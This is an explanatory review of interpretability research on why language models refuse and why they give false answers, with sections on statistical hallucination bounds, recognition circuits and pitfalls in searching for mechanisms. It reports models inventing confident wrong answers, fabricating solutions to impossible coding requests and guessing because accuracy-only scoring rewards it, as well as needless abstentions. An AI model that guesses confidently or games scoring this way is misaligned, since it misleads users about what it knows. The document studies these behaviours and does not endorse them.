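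A classifier trained to distinguish refused safety requests from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge requests, but one trained on knowledge requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety requests, where guessing would score 50%. The second classifier may have relied partly on signs that something was fictional, which would not help with requests about real people.

The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the last layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy" and the knowledge direction favoured words about what is currently available. Son and colleagues therefore propose that a network first determines that it will refuse and then determines the reason. Adding the directions to the activations generally made the models refuse more of the control requests, but the effect was large in Llama and small in Gemma.

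The study was not designed to explain how often models refuse. Son and colleagues kept only the 213 sets in which all six models refused both versions meant to elicit a refusal and answered both controls. This selection fixed the refusal rates at 100% for those versions and 0% for the controls.

### What a direction explains about a rate

Together, these experiments explain how a refusal rate can shift, since a network refuses more often when its activations move along a refusal direction. The direction also explains part of why a model refuses a given request. In Llama 3.1 8B, Epifantsev and colleagues found that activations were most similar to the refusal direction for the open questions that the model usually refused, less similar for those it sometimes refused, and least similar for those it never refused. This finding does not explain what about a request produces the similarity.

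Suppose, as a simplification, that every harmless request has a score along the refusal direction and that the model refuses whenever the score is above a threshold. The refusal rate then depends on both the distribution of scores and the threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model refuses 12% of the requests with a threshold of 1.175 and 2% with a threshold of 2.05.

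The same intervention would identify the same refusal direction in both networks. Adding half a standard deviation to every score would raise the refusal rate from 12% to 25% in the first network and from 2% to 6% in the second. To explain why the first network's rate started at 12%, the developer also needs to know the distribution of the scores and how the chance of refusal depends on them. The distribution depends partly on which requests she chose, and the refusal threshold depends on how the network was trained.

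A researcher can test how much of the refusal rate the direction accounts for. She would take a sample of requests, measure their scores along the direction, record which ones the model refuses, and estimate the chance of refusal at each score. She would then use these estimates to predict the refusal rate on a different mix of requests from their scores alone. If the prediction is accurate, the scores contain most of the information she needs to predict the rate. If the model refuses requests with violent words more often than their scores predict, something besides the score must contribute. Even an accurate prediction would not explain why the threshold for refusal is where it is.

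A change is easier to explain when the network stays the same and only the input differs. In the study of multiple-choice questions, the activations of Llama 3.1 8B were about a third as similar to the refusal direction when the model had to give a letter as when it answered the same questions in open form. Epifantsev and colleagues also identified attention heads that favoured the answer letters. Disabling ten of them lowered the probability of the correct letter from 77% to about 65%, and raised the probability that the response began with "I" from less than 1% to about 5%. Disabling randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

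This supports the explanation that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the heads account for only a small part of the difference, since the probability of an opening "I" was about 50% without the instruction to give a letter. In Qwen3 8B, disabling the corresponding heads did not restore refusals, so the instruction may suppress refusals in another way.

### Differences between models

The existence of a refusal direction cannot by itself explain why one model refuses more than another, because researchers have found such directions in models with very different refusal rates. Arditi and colleagues tested models on 159 harmful requests. Before any intervention, three Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of the requests, while three Qwen models did so for 7% to 9.5%. Llama's default system prompt contained explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's was minimal, so some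 of the difference may have come from the prompts rather than the networks.

The open questions about hazardous subjects show a similar gap. Given the same questions and instruction, Llama 3.1 8B refused 10.1% of the time and Qwen3 8B refused 1.3%. In Qwen, the similarities to the refusal direction were close to zero for every group of questions. That could mean the questions activate its refusal direction less, but Epifantsev and colleagues had few refused questions to analyse and treat the result as only suggestive. A similarity of 0.1 may also mean different things in two networks, since each has its own activation space and threshold.

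Some of the most detailed studies removed differences in refusal rates between models before the analysis. Joad and colleagues chose their steering prompts so that each model started with a refusal rate of 50%, and Son and colleagues kept only requests on which all models behaved alike. Both choices make it easier to compare mechanisms, but they leave no difference in refusal rates to explain.

To explain such a difference, a developer could train copies of one model on different proportions of refusal examples, with several random seeds for each proportion. She could then measure whether the training changed the scores that requests receive, the threshold for refusing, or both. If adjusting one copy's scores to match another's made their refusal rates equal, that would be good evidence that the scores explain the difference. If a gap remained, she would have to look at the threshold or another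 part of the network.

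## False answers: a statistical bound and an internal mechanism for one behaviour

When a model that rarely declines questions lacks an answer, it may make up a plausible but false one, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates.

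The paper derives a minimum rate for such errors from the training data, without referring to any part of a network. Other researchers have found features inside networks that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names and affect whether a model answers. Both are proposed explanations of why models hallucinate, but they may explain different things.

### From judging statements to generating them

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which imitates a large body of text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. The bound applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, so the model's errors can't be copied from it.

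Their proof compares generating statements with judging them. Suppose someone mixes valid statements from the training distribution with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can sort the mixture if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly, and err the share of false statements among those it generates. Then

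err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. When the model answers questions, |V| and |E| count the possible answers to each question.

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 80% of a set of birthday questions. It has seen nothing about the other 20%, so for those it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each question has 364 wrong answers, which makes the threshold 1/364. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just below that threshold, so all of these dates are classified as invalid, including the correct ones. These correct dates make up 20% of the valid half of the mixture, so err_iiv is 10%. With two valid answers per question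 (the right date and "I don't know") and a δ of zero, the bound is 20% − 2/364, or 19.5%. The network's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

If the network instead outputs "I don't know" for every unfamiliar question, it makes no errors. But the training text gives a date in those places, so δ rises to 20 points and the bound drops below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model that never hallucinates, as long as it is miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining works against such miscalibration. They show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as one scales the probabilities above the threshold up or down, so whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would reduce the loss.

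### Facts that appear only once

A developer usually can't list the facts missing from the training text, but she can estimate how often they will come up. If she removed one random mention of a person's birthday, that birthday would be missing from the remaining text only if it was mentioned nowhere else. The share of birthday mentions that are the only mention of that person's birthday, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates the chance that the next question concerns a birthday the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimator, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, had already connected with hallucination.

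For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the 2025 theorem gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. With a hundred million examples and no miscalibration, the exact bound is about 18%. With a million it is under 8%, and with ten thousand it is negative and so gives no information.

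The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 200 people appear once each and 40 famous people appear 20 times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 83% of the people appear only once. The bound applies when each fact is asked about as often as it comes up in the text, so a test full of obscure people could produce a much higher error rate. The errors concern people who never appear in the text, and the singleton rate only indicates how common such people are. A model could memorise the people who appear once, so it need not make errors about them.

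Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly the best possible for facts of this kind.

### Where the bound applies

The theorem treats every answer as random and independent of the others, but real facts often have patterns. Someone called Noel, for example, may well have a birthday in late December. *Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the 2023 version. One is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. A weaker version of this assumption lets the probability vary by up to a fixed factor. *Innovation* also points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, and that fixing this requires a further assumption about probabilities. It separates the claim that calibrated models must hallucinate at all from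 the claim that they do so at about the rate of unseen facts. The second claim needs more support.

Definitions of calibration also vary in strictness. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that a model that gives every statement the same probability can pass if calibration is checked only on all statements together. Checking smaller groups of statements separately requires the model's probabilities to be closer to the true ones. The 2025 theorem needs calibration at only one threshold, a relatively weak condition.

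Even so, assistants may not be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore doesn't directly give a minimum hallucination rate for the chat models that most people use.

The singleton argument also does not cover some kinds of hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, notes that models have often invented references to publications, even though several sources usually mention a real publication, so the singleton rate should be low. The paper suggests that networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. It also cites follow-up experiments as largely corroborating the relationship between hallucination, singletons and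 calibration.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes a guess worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above t. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed used all-or-nothing grading.

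This is an explanation by selection. If developers keep the versions that score best, and versions that guess score better, the models they keep will guess, whatever happens inside them.

The 2026 article tested part of this argument on four leading models of 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. To reduce hallucination, each model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the outcomes, calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

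| Model | Correct / wrong / no answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut false answers in every model but also lowered accuracy. For every model, a developer would reject the check if she looked only at accuracy but adopt it if she applied a one-point penalty for errors.

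This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they caused these models to guess, because the experiment did not vary the models' training or selection. To show causation, one would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they abstain.

### Features that respond to familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a network has information about a particular person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to find features active mostly on known names or mostly on unknown ones, and chose those that worked across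 all four categories. The chosen "unknown" feature in the smaller model was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a non-existent film called *20 Angry Men*.

They then steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown names. Without intervention, it refused to answer some of them. Adding the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost all of them. Modifying the weights so that the network could no longer write to that feature's direction greatly reduced the refusals, while adding the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

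The steering was about twice the usual size of the activations, so it shows what the features can do but not how much they normally contribute. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training used an existing recognition mechanism.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the usual chat format, the model completed a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, with "pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format itself seems to activate, so the model declines by default. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan,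 "known answer" features suppress this default and the model answers.

Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty, but activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan. Most effects needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

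The same circuit may explain a natural error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised his name without recalling a suitable paper. In a related example from the blog post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in Arabic, and steering its recognition features still worked on this false answer. The features evidently track something closer to familiarity than to correctness.

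Lindsey and colleagues studied only a few prompts here and give no success rate. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call their examples a biased sample. The experiments show that such a mechanism can produce a false answer, but they don't measure what share of false answers it produces.

### A test on ten models

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of the mechanistic account on ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed for one. Many such questions contain familiar names, so recognising the name would not be enough to decide whether to answer.

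The margin for each question is the model's highest raw score for a token that could start an answer minus its highest raw score for one that could start an abstention. A positive margin means that the model scores answering above abstaining. On average, margins were positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable.

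Nguyen and colleagues then found a small set of attention heads and other components responsible for the margin in every model, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favour answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to outweigh them. This account differs in emphasis from that of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and recognition suppresses it. Both could be right, since the models and the questions were different.

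Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the reverse effect. These interventions mostly reduced one type of error by increasing the other, as moving a threshold would.

With the answering components removed, the models switched from abstaining to answering (31.7%) far more often than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), the opposite of what the components' name suggests. The components seem to help the network distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, not merely push it to answer.

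A small classifier trained on the components' contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. The same kind of classifier trained on randomly chosen components also scored 69%, which is good evidence that the search found something specific. But most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the baseline figures imply, false answers to unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to about 25%.

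### Four questions for both accounts

Splitting the rate of false answers into two factors makes the accounts easier to compare. Let u be the share of questions whose answer the model lacks, and g the share of those questions that it answers anyway. Ignoring lucky guesses, the rate is u × g. If the model lacks 20% of the answers and always guesses, it answers 20% of questions falsely. If post-training reduces g to 30%, the rate falls to 6%.

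The statistical account explains why nearly any date the model gives for an unseen birthday will be wrong, but the same explanation applies to every unseen birthday. It does not explain why the model guessed about Karpathy and declined a similar question about a less well-known researcher. The recognition circuit offers an explanation of that difference, supported by interventions on both prompts. Neither account fully explains why the model gives one false answer rather than another, though the probability of the answer as text, which affected errors in the cipher tests, probably matters.

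For a calibrated base model, only the statistical account gives a minimum rate of false answers. In such a model, u is about the singleton rate, and g is close to 1 if the training text rarely contains "I don't know". Recognition features can't give this minimum because they don't determine how many facts are missing from the training text. Neither account currently gives a minimum for a chat model. Nguyen and colleagues measured the 27% but did not derive it from the components they found.

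In the table above, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave false answers at nearly the same rate, 28% and 30%. If we count every question a model did not answer correctly as one whose answer it lacked, then u, the share of such questions, was 29% for Gemini and 63% for Claude, and g, the share of them that the model answered anyway, was 97% and 48%. Explaining the difference in u means comparing what the models learned, and explaining the difference in g means comparing how they decide whether to answer. This division is rough, because a model may decline a question it could have answered. The experiment was also not a controlled comparison.

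The coding test in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) isolates g more cleanly because it used 270 requests that no program could satisfy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B invented a solution for 68% of them, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B did so for 37%. Missing facts can't explain this gap, since neither model had a correct program to find. General caution doesn't explain why some models refused more, because only one of 1,547 responses to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal. The gap could come from post-training or from a difference in some internal circuit, and both explanations could be true because post-training changes the network.

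Repeating rare facts in the training data or letting the model search for them should lower the rate of false answers by reducing u. Penalising errors or strengthening abstention features should lower it by reducing g. A developer can also reduce g without knowing the mechanism. For example, the consistency check cut GPT-5's false answers from 44% to 14%. The check may work less well when a model gives the same false answer every time. On the unanswerable questions, a related method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers did little better than chance, while the classifier that used internal components did much better. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of question.

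For base models, therefore, one account explains how often a model lacks the facts, and the other describes a signal that post-training can later use. They come closest to offering rival explanations of why g remains high in chat models. If models guess only because their usual tests reward it, telling them about a penalty for wrong answers should stop the bad guesses. If their estimate of which facts they have learned is wrong, as seems to have happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked about Karpathy, the warning should help only in part.

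In the 2026 article, four models were told how a test would score errors and abstentions, and all four abstained more as the penalty for errors increased. But when the penalty was three points, each model still scored below zero without the consistency check, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were correct. Under that scoring, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. The models therefore responded to the incentive but overestimated their chances of being right. This suggests that misjudgement is part of the explanation, though years of accuracy scoring could have led to training that makes models misjudge what they know.

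## How a search for a mechanism can find one that is not there

Researchers arrived at the internal accounts of refusals and false answers by searching through many directions, features or attention heads and keeping the ones that best fitted the behaviour. A search like this nearly always returns something, even if the network never learned what the researchers think they have found. The result may also be one of many explanations that fit equally well, or an average over several mechanisms.

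### Signals in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons.

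They produced a similar artefact with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on better than chance.

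Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the apparent signs of emotion in the salmon, but it would not remove the probe's result, because the probe made only one prediction per sentence and did well on new sentences. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. If "excellent" appears in 20% of positive sentences and 5% of negative ones, and the two kinds are equally common, a probe that predicts "positive" only when it detects that word is right 57.5% of the time. The activations do carry information about sentiment, but this does not mean that the network learned to represent it.

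Shuffling the sentiment labels and retraining the probe shows whether the activations carry any information about sentiment. A BERT with random weights would probably pass that test. To find out what training added, a researcher has to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights.

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a significance test. They choose a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network and for B random ones. The p-value is

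p = (1 + m)/(B + 1),

where m is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20. A researcher who wanted to test each of BERT's 12 layers and apply the Bonferroni correction would need at least 239 random networks.

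The first test used 1,000 sentences to compare sentiment probes on a trained BERT with probes on random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In a second test, on parts of speech such as noun and verb, probes on the middle layers did beat those on the random networks, although the effect sizes were much smaller than in a comparison with guessing. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network and 72% on random ones, while guessing is right 50% of the time. Training then accounts for 8 percentage points of the accuracy, not the 30 that a comparison with guessing would suggest.

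The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A comparison with twenty random networks is a weak test, and the trained network's advantage over them grew in the later layers, as one would expect if BERT builds up information about sentiment gradually. The researchers call removing dead-salmon artefacts a very low bar for an explanation to clear.

In a third experiment, with a different control, researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. They compared the model with copies that kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere. The embeddings alone contained some geographic information, but the probes did clearly better on the final layers of the trained model than on the random copies, so the later layers had learned something beyond what the embeddings supplied. Randomising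 the embeddings too could not have shown this, because it would have tested the whole network at once.

For a claim about behaviour, a useful control is a random direction of the same length as the one being tested, or randomly chosen components, in the trained network. A random network is often the wrong comparison because it doesn't answer or refuse anything, so it has no refusal rate for a direction to change. Nguyen and colleagues used random components as a control when they tested their account of false answers.

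### Readable features without learning

Sparse autoencoders need such controls because people judge them largely by whether their features seem meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model then described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and used the description to judge which marked words in other examples had activated the feature. Accurate judgements count as evidence that a feature is interpretable.

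The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. They fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared. This suggests that the features in random networks came from regularities in the text that survive random weights, like the word "excellent" in the film reviews.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over words. This entropy is zero if a feature responds to one word and three bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, where most features evidently responded to one word or a few. In the smaller models, the interpretability scores also differed between trained and random networks. The researchers conclude only that a high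 average score is insufficient evidence that autoencoders have found something learned, not that autoencoders fail on trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. The researchers fixed the encoder at random values in one version and the decoder in another, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B. In a third version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

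The third version scored 0.88 for interpretability, close to an ordinary autoencoder's 0.90. Guessing would score 0.5. It also matched or exceeded the ordinary autoencoder on a test of whether changing features could edit one fact while leaving related facts alone.

The third version is not a fully random baseline, however, because it could have learned a good deal. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

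The fully frozen versions give a cleaner comparison, and they often did worse. In one design, the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions captured 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. On the editing test, frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, while ordinary ones scored 0.72 to 0.74. But in at least one setting, a single feature from the frozen-decoder version predicted a concept, such as the topic of a news story, as well as one from the ordinary version, with 70% accuracy. With 73,728 features to choose from, a good match for almost any concept may turn up by chance.

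Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still captured about 71% of the variance because they mostly found the common features. If real networks are similar, a developer could have an accurate reconstruction and still miss the feature behind an uncommon error. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

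### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A network that has learned a task may not have a unique explanation under the tests researchers use. A statistical quantity is identifiable if the available data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, and trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

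One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the rest still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, by finding a cut-off that split its activations into 0s and 1s in a way that fitted the gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 536 each.

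The opposite approach is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether a unit carries an intermediate step, such as "at least one", the researchers copied its activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The unit passes if the output always matches the algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms scored perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

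The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement.

Another network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail shows where some of this ambiguity comes from. Two of its units are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. Depending on the cut-off, each unit can be read as "neither" or "not both". One reading of the circuit labels the first unit "not both" and the second "neither", and another swaps the labels. Both readings fit because XOR is 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false.

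An intervention could distinguish the two readings. Suppose both inputs are 1, but a researcher gives the first unit the activation it has when only one input is 1. On the first reading, "not both" is now true and "neither" is false, so the output should be 1. On the second, "not both" is still false, because the second unit represents it, so the output should be 0 and at most one reading can be right. The circuit readings only had to fit activations that ordinary inputs produce, and some of them differ only for combinations of activations that no ordinary input produces. Similar interventions would probably eliminate many of them.

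Some of the remaining differences are a matter of labelling. Four formulas passed the copying test in this second network, but they form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in swapping 0 and 1 at intermediate steps. The raw counts therefore exaggerate the number of real disagreements, but some remain. No relabelling turns "at least one, but not both" into "A without B, or B without A", and both algorithms had passed interventions in the first network. Those interventions changed one intermediate step at a time, so changing several together might still distinguish them.

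It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A network that has to do many things may have fewer possible explanations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The researchers accept that large models may differ but think someone would have to show why.

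### When any algorithm can fit

In a large network, an intermediate step of an algorithm need not correspond to a single unit. Researchers therefore look for a map from a layer's activations to the algorithm's variables, and then intervene on those variables. If the network responds as the algorithm would, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any function, because under fairly weak assumptions any network then matches any algorithm perfectly. Roughly, the network has to give different activations to different inputs, and its later layers have to be able to produce every output.

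If an XOR network with random weights has different activations for each of the four possible inputs, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, compute whether at least one input was 1, and present the answer as one of the network's variables. To intervene, the map changes that variable and converts the result back into activations that lead to the required output. The map therefore does all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

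Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice on a task where a language model must work out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy under intervention on models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions, which prevents this. But that assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

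In their experiments, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed. This suggests a practical test, in which a researcher fits maps of the same limited flexibility to a trained network and to random copies. If only the trained network allowed a good fit, the map's flexibility alone could not explain it. That would be evidence that training had made the algorithm's variables easier to read, but it would not rule out that another algorithm would fit as well.

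### Agreement between runs and methods

Repeating a search is another way to test whether its result is unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an experiment on part of Llama 3 8B in which autoencoders with 131,000 features, differing only in their random seed, shared just 30% of those features. An older autoencoder design produced more consistent features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

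A feature that appears in only one run may still be useful. Two runs might divide the same information differently, one with a feature for citrus fruit and the other with separate features for lemons and oranges. Agreement between runs also does not prove that the network learned a feature. Two autoencoders trained on the same random network may well agree on features for common words, because both respond to the same text.

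Agreement between different methods is better evidence of a mechanism if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. A probe and an autoencoder can both detect a word that the network never uses. If ablating the proposed feature also changes the output, and ablating random features of the same size does not, that mistake is much less likely.

### Components that stand in for each other

Ablation can also miss a cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023. When they removed components they had identified as causally important, the behaviour did not change, because the network had other ways to produce it.

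Suppose a model answers a set of questions correctly 80% of the time with the help of attention head A. Another head, B, does nothing while A is working, but produces the same signal if A's is missing. If a developer removes A, accuracy stays at 80%, and she might conclude that A has no role. To find A's effect, she can record B's activations during a normal run and hold them at those values while she removes A. Accuracy then falls because B can't replace A's signal.

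Removing head A while holding head B at its normal activity won't reveal what A does if both heads produce the signal all the time and either is enough. B preserves the signal, so only removing both heads reveals what they do. Philosophers call this kind of redundancy overdetermination. Because of it, a complete search takes a lot of computation. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test, and there may also be groups of three or more that can replace each other.

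Redundancy also means that more than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour. A circuit that contains only A reproduces the answers, as does one that contains only B. Both accurately describe something that can produce the behaviour, but a developer who took the first to be the whole mechanism would wrongly expect removing A to disable the behaviour.

Adding a signal can mislead in the opposite way. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing activations may switch on a normally dormant pathway, producing an effect that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation may still be useful if it lets people predict and control the model. Both points apply to the experiments on refusal, where adding a direction changed Gemma's behaviour far more than removing it did. Redundancy may partly explain the difference. A developer who only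 wants to make the model refuse more can use any direction that works, even if it doesn't normally cause refusals.

### One average from two mechanisms

If removing A cuts the success rate from 80% to 40%, A may contribute equally to every prompt, or half the prompts may depend entirely on A while the other half do not use it at all. The developer might describe A as responsible for half of the model's ability, but this is a natural conclusion only in the first case.

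Suppose she has 200 prompts, and the model originally has an 80% chance of succeeding on each. After removing A, she samples ten responses to each prompt. The table shows what she should expect in the two cases.

| Successes out of ten | Every prompt falls to 40% | Half fall to 0%, half stay at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 prompt | 100 prompts |
| 1 to 5 | 166 prompts | 3 prompts |
| 6 to 10 | 33 prompts | 97 prompts |

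The average is 40% in both columns. As with the 60 refusals out of 500, we could not distinguish the two cases from a single response per prompt. Error bars on the average would not help either, because both averages are correct.

If every prompt fell to 40%, she can study A's contribution on almost any of them. If the model does not use A on half the prompts, she has to find out what those prompts have in common and look for another mechanism that handles them. She should confirm the two groups on fresh samples, since some prompts will fall into the wrong group by chance.

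A single mechanism can produce two groups of prompts that respond differently when part of the model is removed. Suppose the model succeeds whenever the total signal from components A and B exceeds a threshold, and some prompts produce a much stronger signal than others. Removing A would make the model fail on the weaker prompts but not the stronger ones, even though it uses the same mechanism for all of them. Removing B instead of A provides a check. If there is a single mechanism, the model should fail mostly on the same weak prompts. If one group depends on A and the other on B, the model should fail on the prompts where it still succeeded without A.

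### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues give a real example of networks that solve the same task by different methods. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The task used 59 numbers instead of 12.

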